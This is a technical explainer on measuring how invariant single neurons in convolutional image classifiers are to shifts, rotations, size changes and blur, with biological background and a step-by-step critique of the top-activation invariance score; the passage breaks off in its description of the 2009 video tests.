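# Measuring whether single neurons in convolutional image classifiers are invariant to image transformations

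## What it means for a neuron to be invariant

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes an image, as a grid of pixel values, and returns a category such as "dog" or "bus". To do this, it computes many intermediate values, each the output of one artificial neuron. Researchers commonly interpret a neuron as a feature detector, whose value is high when a feature such as a dog's nose is in the image and low when it is not. A neuron is invariant to a transformation, such as a shift, rotation, change of size or blur, if its value stays the same or nearly the same when the image is transformed that way.

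Invariance matters because photographs of one object differ in all these ways while the correct label stays the same. One natural guess is that a classifier handles such changes through neurons whose outputs stay the same. *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009) proposed a suite of tests that measure the invariance of each neuron without relying on the classifier's accuracy.

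### The parts of a convolutional classifier

In the university lecture slides *Deep Learning*, Ghodsi (2015) defines convolutional networks as neural networks that use convolution in place of general matrix multiplication in at least one layer. Convolution uses a filter, which is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight above it and adds up the products. It repeats this calculation with the same weights at every position. The resulting grid of numbers, called a feature map, shows how well each part of the image matches the filter's pattern.

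A layer has many filters, and each produces its own feature map, or channel. Filters in the second layer take all the channels of the first as input, so they can match combinations of patterns, and each later layer combines the channels of the layer before it in the same way. Training sets the weights, adjusting them until the network labels its training images correctly.

After each convolution, the network applies an activation function, which is a fixed rule, to every number separately. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The activation of a neuron with a ReLU is therefore never negative, and it is typically zero where the neuron's pattern is absent.

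Pooling layers shrink the feature maps. Max-pooling with a window and stride of two replaces each 2-by-2 block of a map with the largest number in it, halving the map's height and width. At the top of the network, the final layers turn the last feature maps into one score per category, and the network predicts the category with the highest score. Some networks do this with fully connected layers, which give every position of every map its own weight. Others first use global average pooling, which averages each map down to a single number. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) explains that this difference matters for shifts because a fully connected layer is sensitive to where a feature lies on the map, while global average pooling is not.

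### One position or a whole channel

A layer with C channels of height H and width W computes H × W × C numbers. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, count each number as a separate activation, so a neuron is one channel at one position. By that convention, a layer with 256 channels of 56 by 56 positions has 802,816 neurons. Many people also use "neuron" to mean a whole channel, which would give the same layer 256 neurons. The two usages can give opposite answers about whether a neuron is invariant.

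Take a single row of a feature map, from a filter that matches a vertical edge, for an image with one such edge:

| | Feature map (positions 1 to 6) | Neuron at position 3 | Maximum over the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Image shifted right by one | 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 | 0 | 5 |

When the image shifts, the neuron at position 3 stops responding, and its neighbour at position 4, which has the same weights, responds instead. Anyone who tests the first neuron alone will correctly conclude that it is highly sensitive to shifts, even though the maximum over the channel is unchanged.

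A shift is guaranteed to preserve the channel's maximum only if the network computes the map at every position. Suppose that the layer keeps only positions 1, 3 and 5, as a layer with a stride of two does. The original image now gives 0, 5, 0 and the shifted one gives 0, 0, 0, so the maximum falls from 5 to 0. Real feature maps are smoother than this one, so the loss is usually partial. Shifting the original image by two positions gives 0, 0, 5, and the maximum is 5 again. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) shows that the output shifts with the input only when the input shift is a multiple of the stride. If a network keeps every fourth value, for example, an input shift of four moves the output by exactly one.

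Max-pooling has the same weakness. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives the example of the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which max-pooling in pairs turns into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal is first shifted by one step, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The maximum over the channel stays the same, but the average, which a network with global average pooling passes to its final layer, doubles. Strides also multiply from layer to layer. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) puts the combined factor at 60 for the deep network InceptionResnetV2, so exact invariance can be expected for only one shift in 3,600.

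A researcher who wants one figure per channel has to combine the positions, and the order of operations affects the result. Quiroga and colleagues measure the variance at each position and then average those variances over the map. In the table above, this method counts the moving peak as change at two positions. Taking the maximum over the map first and then measuring its variance would show no change. The choice matters less for a blur, which leaves features in place, than for a shift or a rotation, which moves them.

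### Invariance, equivariance, selectivity, robustness

Write a(x) for a neuron's activation on an image x, and t(x) for the transformed image. The neuron is invariant to t if

$$a(t(x)) = a(x) \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

A neuron is invariant to a set of transformations, such as all rotations by up to 15 degrees, if its activation is the same for every transformation in the set.

Equivariance is the wider notion, and it usually applies to a feature map or a layer. A function f is equivariant to t if its output changes in a predictable way:

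$$f(t(x)) = t'(f(x)),$$

where t′ is some fixed operation on the output. In the table, t shifts the image and t′ shifts the feature map by the same amount. The two operations need not resemble each other; Quiroga and colleagues illustrate a case in which rotating the input slides the feature map sideways. Invariance is the special case in which t′ does nothing. An equivariant layer has kept the information about where the feature is, or how it is turned, and an invariant one has discarded it.

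Selectivity has no single agreed formula. The idea is that a neuron responds strongly to few images and weakly to the rest, so one simple version sets a threshold θ and asks that

$$\Pr[a(x) > \theta]$$

be small over ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues set each neuron's threshold so that this share is one percent.

Robustness belongs to the classifier and not to any neuron in it. If c(x) is the category that the network chooses and y the correct one, the network is robust to t when

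$$\Pr[c(t(x)) = y] \approx \Pr[c(x) = y],$$

that is, when accuracy does not fall on transformed images. Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, draw the same line between the terms: robustness for accuracy, invariance for the internal representation. Zhang uses a third quantity, consistency, which is the share of cases in which two shifted copies of an image receive the same label. A network can be perfectly consistent and wrong, so consistency is not robustness either.

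A neuron that outputs 3 for every image satisfies the definition of invariance exactly, for every transformation, but it detects nothing. The same is true of a ReLU neuron stuck at zero. Jang and colleagues add a less obvious case, in which a working dog-nose detector outputs zero for a picture of a bus, both before and after the picture is blurred. The neuron's output is invariant here too, but this doesn't show whether the neuron would still detect a blurred nose, and it doesn't help the network to recognise the bus. Invariance is therefore informative only on images that activate the neuron, and only if the neuron is selective, so a useful test can't simply compare activations before and after a transformation and average over all images.

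The two requirements also conflict. A neuron can easily become more invariant by responding to more inputs, but this makes it less selective, and responding only to one exact arrangement of pixels has the opposite effect. Goodfellow and colleagues say this conflict is why learning invariant features is nontrivial.

### Where the idea comes from

The notion is older than convolutional networks. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from single cells in anaesthetised cats while they projected patterns of light onto a screen. They classified 233 of 303 cells as "simple". A typical simple cell fired for a slit or edge of light at one orientation and one place; turning the slit by 5 to 10 degrees was usually enough to weaken the response greatly, and for cells that preferred an edge a slight change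 of position did the same. The other 70 cells were "complex". One of these needed a horizontal slit, but the slit could lie anywhere in a region about 3 degrees across. (Even this cell was not wholly indifferent to position: it fired when the light came on in the lower half of the region and when it went off in the upper half.)

Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell collects the outputs of several simple cells with the same orientation and slightly different positions. An edge anywhere in the region excites one of the simple cells, which then excites the complex cell. They called this scheme tentative and noted that the complex cell is in one sense less selective than the simple cells that feed it. They argued that without such an arrangement, the brain would need thousands of cells for each form, one for each position on the retina, and further sets for each kind of distortion.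 Max-pooling uses the same arrangement, with copies of one filter at neighbouring positions in place of the simple cells. The early models that Goodfellow and colleagues cite as forerunners, including the 1982 neocognitron, also alternate layers of feature detectors with layers of pooling.

Recordings from people revealed a more striking kind of invariance. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. One patient saw 87 pictures, and a unit in that patient's hippocampus fired for all seven that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and for almost none of the others. It did not respond to pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt. A unit in another patient fired for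 photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

Of the 993 units recorded, some of which were small groups of cells that the electrode could not separate, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those met the statistical criterion for invariance. Responsive units were highly selective, reacting on average to 2.8 percent of the pictures. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that one neuron stands for one person, because they had time to show each patient only a tiny fraction of possible images, and some units responded to two people. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston neuron turned out to respond to her co-star Lisa Kudrow as well. A test of an artificial neuron can likewise establish what it responds to only among the images included in the test.

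These recordings also don't settle how similar a neuron's responses must be for it to count as invariant. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) distinguish two meanings of invariance in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*. In the weaker sense, a neuron responds more to its favourite object than to others, though its response may be weaker for some versions of that object. In the stronger sense, its responses to the different versions are indistinguishable. They showed each stimulus 30 times to have enough data to tell which sense applied. They could predict which picture the patient was seeing from the strength of the response in only 7 of 35 neurons, so most of these neurons came close to the stronger kind of invariance.

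Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, measured the weaker kind of invariance in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. For each of 127 neurons, they computed the correlation between its responses to ten objects and its responses to the same objects transformed. A correlation ignores overall strength, so a neuron whose responses all fell by half would still score 1. They matched the transformations so that each changed the pixels by the same total amount. With the larger changes, about 42 percent of neurons kept a significant correlation across size and position, compared with 28 percent across rotation in the plane and in depth. VGG-16, an artificial network, showed a similar order. It therefore makes little sense to call a neuron invariant without naming the transformation and how large it is.

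Goodfellow and colleagues use another criterion, whether the activation stays above the neuron's threshold. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 for a dog's nose, 6 for the same nose rotated, and 1 for everything else. The neuron has kept its preference, and its responses are distinguishable. It passes the threshold criterion only if its threshold is below 6.

### Two explanations of a robust classifier

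Convolutional networks become robust to many transformations, such as blur and noise, when their training images include those transformations. Jang and colleagues describe two possible explanations. In the first, the network develops invariant neurons. For example, a neuron that detects noses learns to respond to both sharp and blurred noses, and the later layers work as before. In the second, different parts of the network specialise, some in transformed images and some in ordinary ones.

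Two neurons are enough to show that the second account is possible. Suppose neuron A outputs 8 for a sharp nose and 0 for a blurred one, and neuron B does the reverse. If the final layer adds their outputs, they contribute 8 to the score for "dog" either way. The classifier is robust, but neither neuron is close to invariant, and both would fail a test of single neurons. Their sum is invariant, just as Hubel and Wiesel's complex cell tolerates shifts that the simple cells feeding it do not. The dispute is therefore about particular layers and how early in the network the invariance appears. There is little to dispute at the top, because in any robust classifier the score for the correct category has to stay above the others.

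The accounts do lead to different predictions for categories that the network has never seen transformed. Suppose that training includes blurred pictures of some categories and only sharp pictures of the others. If the network's feature detectors are invariant to blur, the benefit of training on blurred pictures should carry over to the second group, because a blurred picture of any object produces nearly the same activations as the sharp one. The benefit may not carry over if the network relies on neurons specialised for blur, since those neurons have learned only from the first group and nothing in the training ties them to the second. Jang and colleagues use the term "across-category robustness" for accuracy on transformed images from the second group.

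## How a top-activation test is built, and what each step assumes

The two explanations of a robust classifier differ in what they imply about single neurons, so deciding between them requires measuring single neurons. Goodfellow and colleagues test a neuron only on the inputs that activate it most. If they simply compared its activations before and after a transformation on any input, a dead neuron, a constant neuron, and a nose detector shown an image without a nose would all appear invariant. They find the level that the neuron's activation exceeds on one percent of ordinary inputs, collect the inputs with the highest activations, transform them, and count how often the activation stays above that level.

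Every step involves a choice, and several of these choices can change a neuron's score even if the network stays the same. The running example in this section tests whether one neuron in an image classifier is invariant to changes of size, using 10,000 photographs.

### Ordinary inputs and the threshold

The tester first chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs, P(x). Goodfellow and colleagues define a new distribution for each test, such as one of striped patterns or one of video patches. For a classifier, the natural choice is its test images, which here are the 10,000 photographs.

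Write aᵢ(x) for the activation of neuron i on input x. The neuron fires on x if its activation exceeds a threshold tᵢ:

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i\,a_i(x) > t_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The sign sᵢ is either 1 or −1; treat it as 1 for now. The global firing rate is the share of ordinary inputs on which the neuron fires,

$$G(i) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x)}[f_i(x)],$$

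and the tester picks tᵢ so that G(i) = 0.01. With 10,000 photographs, this means sorting the neuron's activations and putting the threshold between the 100th and the 101st.

Each neuron needs its own threshold because the scale of its activations is arbitrary. Jang and colleagues point out that multiplying a neuron's output by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's performance unchanged. This rescaling doesn't change how the photographs rank by activation, so a threshold based on rank selects the same ones.

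Sometimes no threshold gives exactly one percent, because the neuron repeats one value on many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues then accept a firing rate above one percent, as close to it as the ties allow. (Their paper asks for the smallest threshold with G(i) > 0.01, but this can't be the intention. G falls as the threshold rises, so the smallest such threshold would make the neuron fire on everything.)

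The rule works well enough for a neuron that saturates. If the neuron saturates at exactly 1 on 300 of the 10,000 photographs, for example, it fires on those 300 and G is 0.03. The rule works badly for a very selective ReLU neuron. Suppose a neuron is positive on 60 photographs and zero on the rest. A threshold of zero gives G = 0.006, which is too low for the rule, so the rule requires a threshold below zero, at which the neuron fires on every photograph and G is 1. A sensible tester would break the rule here and accept 0.006.

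### What firing is supposed to show

Goodfellow and colleagues treat a neuron's firing as a sign that some feature is present in the input. People don't need to have a name for the feature, so nobody has to label anything. Someone who names the feature by looking at the neuron's strongest images risks getting it wrong.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded activations in AlexNet, an early deep classifier. They used 721,536 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Of the 60 photographs that activated one unit most strongly, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, which would make the unit a butterfly detector by a common standard. But the set included 1,241 Monarch photographs. The rest activated the unit less strongly, and 72 gave an activation of zero. Gale and colleagues conclude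 that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more frequent in Monarchs than in other categories.

At the one percent threshold, this unit would fire on about 7,200 of the photographs. Only 1,241 photographs show Monarchs, so more than four in five of the images it fires on must show something else. It would also fail to fire on at least 72 Monarchs in their ordinary poses. If the unit kept firing on rotated copies of its 20 strongest images, a tester could rightly call it invariant to rotation for whatever feature those images share, but would be wrong to call it an invariant butterfly neuron.

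### Why one percent

Nothing about a neuron guarantees that its feature occurs in one percent of the inputs. The mismatch is easy to see for a neuron that responds to a whole category. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, apply the test to networks trained on three standard image collections. In balanced test sets of these sizes, one percent comes to very different numbers of categories:

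| Test images | Number of images | Categories | One percent of the images | In whole categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 10 | 100 | a tenth of one |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | exactly one |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,000 | 500 | ten |

A neuron that responded to every picture of one category and to nothing else would fit the threshold only in CIFAR-100. In CIFAR-10 it would count as firing on only a tenth of the pictures in its category. In ImageNet it would count as firing on 500 images, of which 50 would belong to its category and the other 450 would be included only because the threshold requires 500.

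Both mismatches distort the score, in opposite directions. Take a neuron whose activation is between 8 and 12 for a dog's nose, 40 percent lower for the same nose rotated, and close to 1 for everything else. Its score depends on how many of the photographs contain dogs' noses. If half a percent do, the threshold falls among the other photographs, just above 1, and every rotated nose passes. If two percent do, the threshold falls among the noses, at about 10, and no rotated nose passes.

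The threshold may often be too low for late layers. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) presents a method for automatically describing neurons in words, and checks the descriptions on a wider range of images for the most interpretable neurons in two layers of classifiers. The descriptions matched the top 0.1 percent of images quite well, but images from the top 1 and 5 percent began to show concepts only slightly related to the description. The paper attributes this to the image collection having few examples of each high-level concept. A tester who uses the one percent threshold on such a neuron will count it as firing on images that lack the feature, so a transformed image can pass even when the feature is no longer recognisable to the neuron.

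*Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023) instead counts an image as a positive example if its activation is at least half of the neuron's highest. This lets the firing rate differ between neurons, as it should if some features are rarer than others, but a single outlier can raise the threshold above the activation of every other image.

Quiroga and colleagues object that nothing justifies the figure of one percent. They also object that finding a percentile takes a lot of memory, because it means storing each neuron's activation for every image. For a layer with 802,816 neurons and 10,000 photographs, that is about 32 gigabytes at four bytes per number. But the threshold depends only on each neuron's 101 largest activations, and a running list of those takes about a hundredth of the space.

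Jang and colleagues grant that the threshold removes inactive and constant neurons, as intended, but they raise the more serious worry that it also discards a neuron's activity on the other 99 percent of images. The test alone can't show how much of that activity helps the classifier, so they use ablation to check this for their own threshold.

### Choosing the sign

Some neurons signal their feature with a low value. Most of the networks in the 2009 tests were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input. Their neurons used the tanh activation function, whose output runs from −1 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that such neurons are as likely to signal a feature with a low value as with a high one. They computed the score with sᵢ = 1 and again with sᵢ = −1, which counts a neuron as firing when its activation is unusually low, and kept the sign that gave the higher score. For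 networks trained to keep their neurons' average activation low, they assumed sᵢ = 1.

A ReLU makes the choice of sign unnecessary. The butterfly unit of Gale and colleagues gave exactly zero on 596,734 photographs, or 83 percent of the total. With a negative sign, it would fire on all of them at once, so G could not fall below 0.83. Since the score is a proportion divided by G, it could not exceed about 1.2.

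The test leaves out one end of the neuron's range, whichever sign the tester picks. This loses information about some biological neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* describes work on visual cortex cells that respond above their resting rate to one kind of feature and fall below it for another.

For this reason, *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) characterises each cell by the images, out of 1.2 million, that activate it most and least, and warns that the strongest images alone would cover only half of the range that matters.

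Because their networks pass on the positive and negative parts of each filter's output separately, Shang and colleagues take the absolute value of the output, so a strongly negative output counts as firing just as a strongly positive one does. A horizontal flip turns a light-to-dark edge into a dark-to-light one, which reverses the sign of a simple edge filter's output but leaves its absolute value unchanged. Such a filter can therefore pass a test with flips because of how the tester defined firing.

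### Collecting the strongest inputs

Next, the tester collects Z, a set of inputs that bring the neuron close to its maximum activation. Goodfellow and colleagues give no general rule for the size of Z. In the running example, Z holds the 20 photographs, out of 10,000, that activate the neuron most strongly.

The size of Z matters because it determines how far an activation can fall before the neuron stops firing. If Z held all 100 photographs above the threshold, the weakest would barely exceed it, and the slightest drop would count as a failure. The 20th strongest has more room, but how much depends on how the neuron's activations are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution around zero, the 20th strongest photograph can lose about 19 percent of its activation before the neuron stops firing. If the neuron instead has a long tail of very strong responses, where doubling the activation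 level leaves a quarter as many photographs above it, the 20th strongest can lose about 55 percent. A transformation that cuts every activation by 30 percent would therefore leave the second neuron firing on all of Z, while the first would stop firing on the weakest photographs in Z.

The test also assumes that the collection contains the neuron's preferred feature. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) found that the strongest activation in a random sample of ImageNet grows slowly with sample size, roughly with the logarithm of the number of images. In the higher layers, the strongest activation was significantly lower in samples from 10 categories than in equally large samples from all 1,000. If the collection is small or uniform, Z may contain only images that activate the neuron moderately, and the test then measures whether the neuron keeps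 responding to a feature it only partly prefers.

A neuron may also have several preferred features. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, warns that the nine images that activate a neuron most strongly, which are commonly used to inspect it, may reflect only one of these features. If a neuron responds to both noses and wheels but Z contains only images of noses, the score measures only its tolerance for transformed noses.

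### Transforming them and counting

A transformation function τ(x, γ) turns an input x into a new version, and the number γ sets the amount, such as the angle of a rotation. The transformation set of x is

$$T(x) = \{\tau(x, \gamma) \mid \gamma \in \Gamma\},$$

where Γ is a limited range of amounts, for example all rotations of less than 15 degrees. Goodfellow and colleagues require that a larger γ should mean a version less similar in meaning to the original. The local firing rate is then the share of transformed versions on which the neuron fires, averaged over the strongest inputs:

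$$L(i) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{z \in Z} \frac{1}{|T(z)|} \sum_{x \in T(z)} f_i(x).$$

*Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) applies the test to convolutional networks, using ten image sizes from 0.3 to 1.2 times the original in steps of 0.1. With the same ten sizes, the running example has 20 × 10 = 200 images. If the neuron fires on 130 of them, L = 130/200 = 0.65.

This count is fair only if each version still contains the feature and differs from the original only by the transformation. At 0.3 times its size, a nose 20 pixels wide is 6 pixels wide, and the nostrils may vanish. If a neuron stops firing because its feature is gone, that doesn't show that it lacks invariance. Shrinking a photograph also leaves an empty border. If the tester fills it with black, a neuron that responds to dark frames will respond to every shrunken image because of the added border. Quiroga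 and colleagues fill the border with reflections of the image to keep the pixels close to their original distribution.

For shifts and rotations, the tester must decide where on the feature map to look. Shang and colleagues count a filter as firing only if it fires at the same location for both the original and the transformed image. Their transformations for the CIFAR images include shifts of 3 pixels, so a response that moves with the feature can count as a failure.

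Counting also doesn't measure how much the activation changes. With a threshold of 5, a neuron that drops from 10 to 5.1 passes and one that drops from 5.2 to 4.9 fails, although the first lost about half of its activation and the second only 6 percent. Jang and colleagues use a graded measure instead. They divide the difference between the two activations by their sum and subtract the result from 1. The first neuron scores 0.68 and the second 0.97.

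The average also doesn't show which versions the neuron fails on. The 130 firings that give L = 0.65 could mean that the neuron tolerates moderate changes of size in every photograph and fails at the smallest sizes. They could also mean that it fires on all ten versions of 12 photographs and on little beyond the original of the other 8, as it might if Z mixed two different features.

### Reading the score

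The invariance score divides the local firing rate by the global one:

$$S(i) = \frac{L(i)}{G(i)}.$$

In the example, S = 0.65/0.01 = 65. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the balance between the two rates to the trade-off between recall and precision in detection. Recall is the share of real cases that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The comparison is loose because measuring precision requires knowing which ordinary inputs contain the feature, and the test has no such labels.

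L cannot exceed 1, so with G at 0.01 the highest possible score, S, is 100. If a neuron's responses to transformed images are unrelated to its preference, it fires on them about as often as on any other input, one time in a hundred, so L is about 0.01 and S is about 1. S can also fall below 1, and it is 0 if the transformation stops the neuron from firing at all.

The threshold fixes G at 0.01 for every neuron, so dividing by G only multiplies L by 100 and cannot change which neuron scores higher. In practice, the threshold ensures selectivity, although Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the denominator. An unselective neuron with slightly noisy output gets a high threshold that its output exceeds only by chance, so it scores about 1 once the inputs change. The denominator matters only when ties push G above 0.01. For example, a neuron that outputs 3 for every image has G = 1 and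 L = 1 under the rule for ties, so its score is also 1.

The low end of the scale shifts if the transformation set includes the untransformed image, as the ten sizes do, since one of them is 1.0. Every photograph in Z fires the neuron by construction, so at least one version in ten must fire it. L cannot fall below 0.1, and S cannot fall below 10. In general, a set of m versions that includes the original has a floor of 100/m:

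| Neuron | Score without the original in the set | Score with the original in a set of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on every version | 100 | 100 |
| Fires on changed versions only by chance | about 1 | about 11 |
| Never fires on a changed version | 0 | 10 |

In the running example, 20 of the 130 firings come from the originals. The neuron fires on 110 of the 180 changed photographs, or 61 percent, so leaving out the originals would lower its score from 65 to 61. The correction is much larger for weak neurons. In a set of this kind, a neuron with a score of 15, which may seem well above chance, fires on fewer than 6 percent of the changed images.

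The range of Γ has a similar effect. Suppose a neuron fires whenever the feature is between 0.8 and 1.2 times its original size. It scores 50 on the ten sizes above, but 100 if the tester stops at 0.8.

### Averaging over neurons

To score a whole network N, Goodfellow and colleagues take the m neurons in its deepest layer, rank them by S, and average the best k = pm of them:

$$\mathrm{Inv}_p(N) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} S(i).$$

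The test discards the rest because a good network may use separate groups of neurons to represent an object's orientation, position and identity. The orientation neurons should respond differently when the object turns, so averaging over all neurons would lower the network's invariance score even when those neurons are working correctly.

The choice of p can reverse a comparison. Suppose layer A has two neurons that score 80 and eight that score 5, while all ten neurons in layer B score 40. Layer A scores higher with p = 0.2 (80 to 40), but layer B scores higher with p = 1 (40 to 20). Papers differ in the value they use. Goodfellow and colleagues use p = 1 in one experiment and p = 0.2 in another, *Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* uses 0.2, and Shang and colleagues average over all the filters in a layer.

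Quiroga and colleagues object that the 2009 paper offers no method for setting p and no support for the idea of separate groups, and that different transformations may need different values of p. Evidence from the monkey brain gives their objection some support. Of the 127 neurons that Ratan Murty and Arun recorded, 51 were invariant to the larger change of size and 57 to the larger change of position. If the two properties were independent, about 23 neurons would have both, but 31 did. The same neurons also tended to be invariant to rotation. Artificial networks may be organised differently, but a tester can't simply assume that they contain the separate groups that justify a small p.

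Choosing by score also inflates the result. If every neuron in a layer fires on transformed images purely by chance, and each is tested on 200 of these images with no originals among them, the average score should be 1. Keeping the better of two signs for each neuron raises the average to about 1.4 if the two scores are independent. Averaging only the best 20 percent of these neurons raises it to about 2.4. These figures treat the 200 responses as independent, but a neuron's responses to the ten versions of one photograph are probably correlated. If they were always identical, there would be only 20 independent trials, and the averages of 1.4 and 2.4 would become about 1.8 and 5.9.

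This error is small on a scale of 100, and it mostly cancels when a tester treats two networks alike. It can mislead when the tester treats them differently, for example by choosing one network's signs by score and fixing the other's in advance. The tester can avoid the error by choosing the signs and the best neurons on half of the photographs and computing the scores on the other half.

### Comparing one transformation with another

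Suppose a neuron scores 80 for shifts and 40 for rotations. It may tolerate shifts better, or the tester may have chosen small shifts and large rotations. Pixels and degrees can't be compared directly, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone. Ratan Murty and Arun call such comparisons uninterpretable unless the changes to the image are equal, and their experiment on monkeys shows one way to equalize them.

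They began by turning each object in depth, by 30 degrees for a small change and 75 degrees for a large one, and added up the absolute differences in pixel intensity between the turned object and the original. Then they shifted the original until the sum of differences was the same, and did likewise for size and for rotation in the plane. The matching amounts varied from object to object. These are the averages, for objects that were 5.5 degrees of visual angle along their longer side:

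| Turn in depth | Matching size | Matching shift | Matching rotation in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 0.87 times the original | 0.9 degrees of visual angle | 11 degrees |
| 75 degrees | 0.71 times the original | 2.7 degrees of visual angle | 40 degrees |

When the changes were small, the neurons' invariance to the four transformations did not differ significantly. The neurons were more invariant to changes in size and position than to the two kinds of rotation only when the changes were large. Someone who compared a large shift with a small rotation could have missed this difference.

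A tester could build the same matching into a top-activation test by choosing γ separately for each photograph in Z. But the sum of pixel differences is a crude measure. Ratan Murty and Arun concede that equal changes in the pixels may not be equal changes in the signals that reach the neurons from earlier stages of vision. Their objects also stood on a black background, so once a shift has carried an object clear of its old outline, moving it further doesn't increase the sum.

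Comparing two networks on the same transformation avoids most of this problem, but only if their neurons respond to areas of similar size. In the convolutional network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested, a pooling neuron in the first layer depends on a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, and one in the second layer on 31 by 31. A 5-pixel shift moves a feature almost halfway across the smaller patch but less than a sixth of the way across the larger one. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore warn against comparing this network's scores directly with those of their autoencoders, whose neurons depend on patches of other sizes.

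## Tests with gratings and natural video in 2009

Goodfellow and colleagues published their test three years before AlexNet. They trained their networks without labels, on photographs of outdoor scenes free of man-made objects, so the networks were not classifiers. The results are mostly of historical interest, but they show how the score behaves in practice, and later papers cite them as evidence that invariance grows with depth.

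### The networks

Most of the tests used stacked autoencoders. The first layer turns a patch x of 14 by 14 pixels into activations h, and a second set of weights tries to rebuild the patch from them:

$$h = \tanh(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = \tanh(W_2 h + b_2).$$

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂. Once this difference is acceptably small for one layer, the next layer is added on top and trained in turn. Each first-layer neuron has its own weights for the whole patch, so the design does not favour invariance.

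The other network was a convolutional deep belief network, a design that Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, introduced the same year. It applies the same filters at every position, as a convolutional classifier does, but its training aims to make the training images probable under the model. Each pooling neuron covers a 2-by-2 block of filter positions. If I₁ to I₄ measure how well the filter matches at those four positions, the pooling neuron's activation is

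$$\frac{e^{I_1} + e^{I_2} + e^{I_3} + e^{I_4}}{1 + e^{I_1} + e^{I_2} + e^{I_3} + e^{I_4}}.$$

Swapping two of the four values doesn't change the result, so a feature can move within the block with little effect on the neuron, whatever the filter has learned.

### The grating test

A grating is a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. The pixel at position (x, y) has the intensity

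$$I(x, y) = b + a \sin\big(\omega(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta - \phi)\big),$$

where b is the average brightness, a the contrast, ω the frequency (how tightly the stripes are packed), θ their orientation and φ their phase. Changing φ slides the stripes sideways, which makes it a test of translation, and changing θ turns them.

The choice of gratings comes from physiology. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* defines complex cells by their strong response to gratings, which varies little with the gratings' phase. The phase test therefore measures whether an artificial neuron behaves like one of Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells.

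Goodfellow and colleagues used four frequencies (2, 4, 6 and 8) and 21 values each for orientation and phase, from 0 to π in steps of π/20. That makes 4 × 21 × 21 = 1,764 gratings, so a neuron with a global firing rate of one percent fires on 17 or 18 of them. After finding a grating that strongly activates the neuron, they varied one parameter and held the others fixed. Phase moved by up to π in either direction in steps of π/20, and orientation by up to π in steps of π/40, or 4.5 degrees. (The main text of the paper says that the rotation test changes ω, which would alter the width of the stripes. A footnote gives θ, and only θ fits a test of rotation.)

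At all four frequencies, a phase change of π slides the stripes by at least one full period, so the test covers every position they can take. The rotation test covers every orientation, including stripes at right angles to the preferred ones. This is much wider than the paper's own example of a suitable range, rotation by less than 15 degrees. A neuron tuned as finely as Hubel and Wiesel's typical simple cell would fail on most of the set, and a neuron would have to respond regardless of orientation to get a perfect score.

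Researchers still show gratings to networks, but often to find which stripes activate a neuron most, and they then remove phase from the measurement. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* keeps only the phase that activates each neuron most. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* averages each channel's responses over phases and positions. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, take the root mean square over four phases in vision transformers, which mix information from the whole image from the first layer on. Any of these procedures can find the same preferred stripes for a neuron that responds to them in only one position as for one that responds in all positions, so they measure selectivity but not invariance to phase.

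### The video test

Gratings can only slide, turn or change frequency. To test other changes, Goodfellow and colleagues filmed natural scenes at 60 frames a second, with separate videos for translation, rotation in the plane of the image (2-D) and rotation in depth (3-D). They reduced the frames to 320 by 180 pixels, removed the coarsest and finest detail with a band-pass filter, and evened out the contrast over time.

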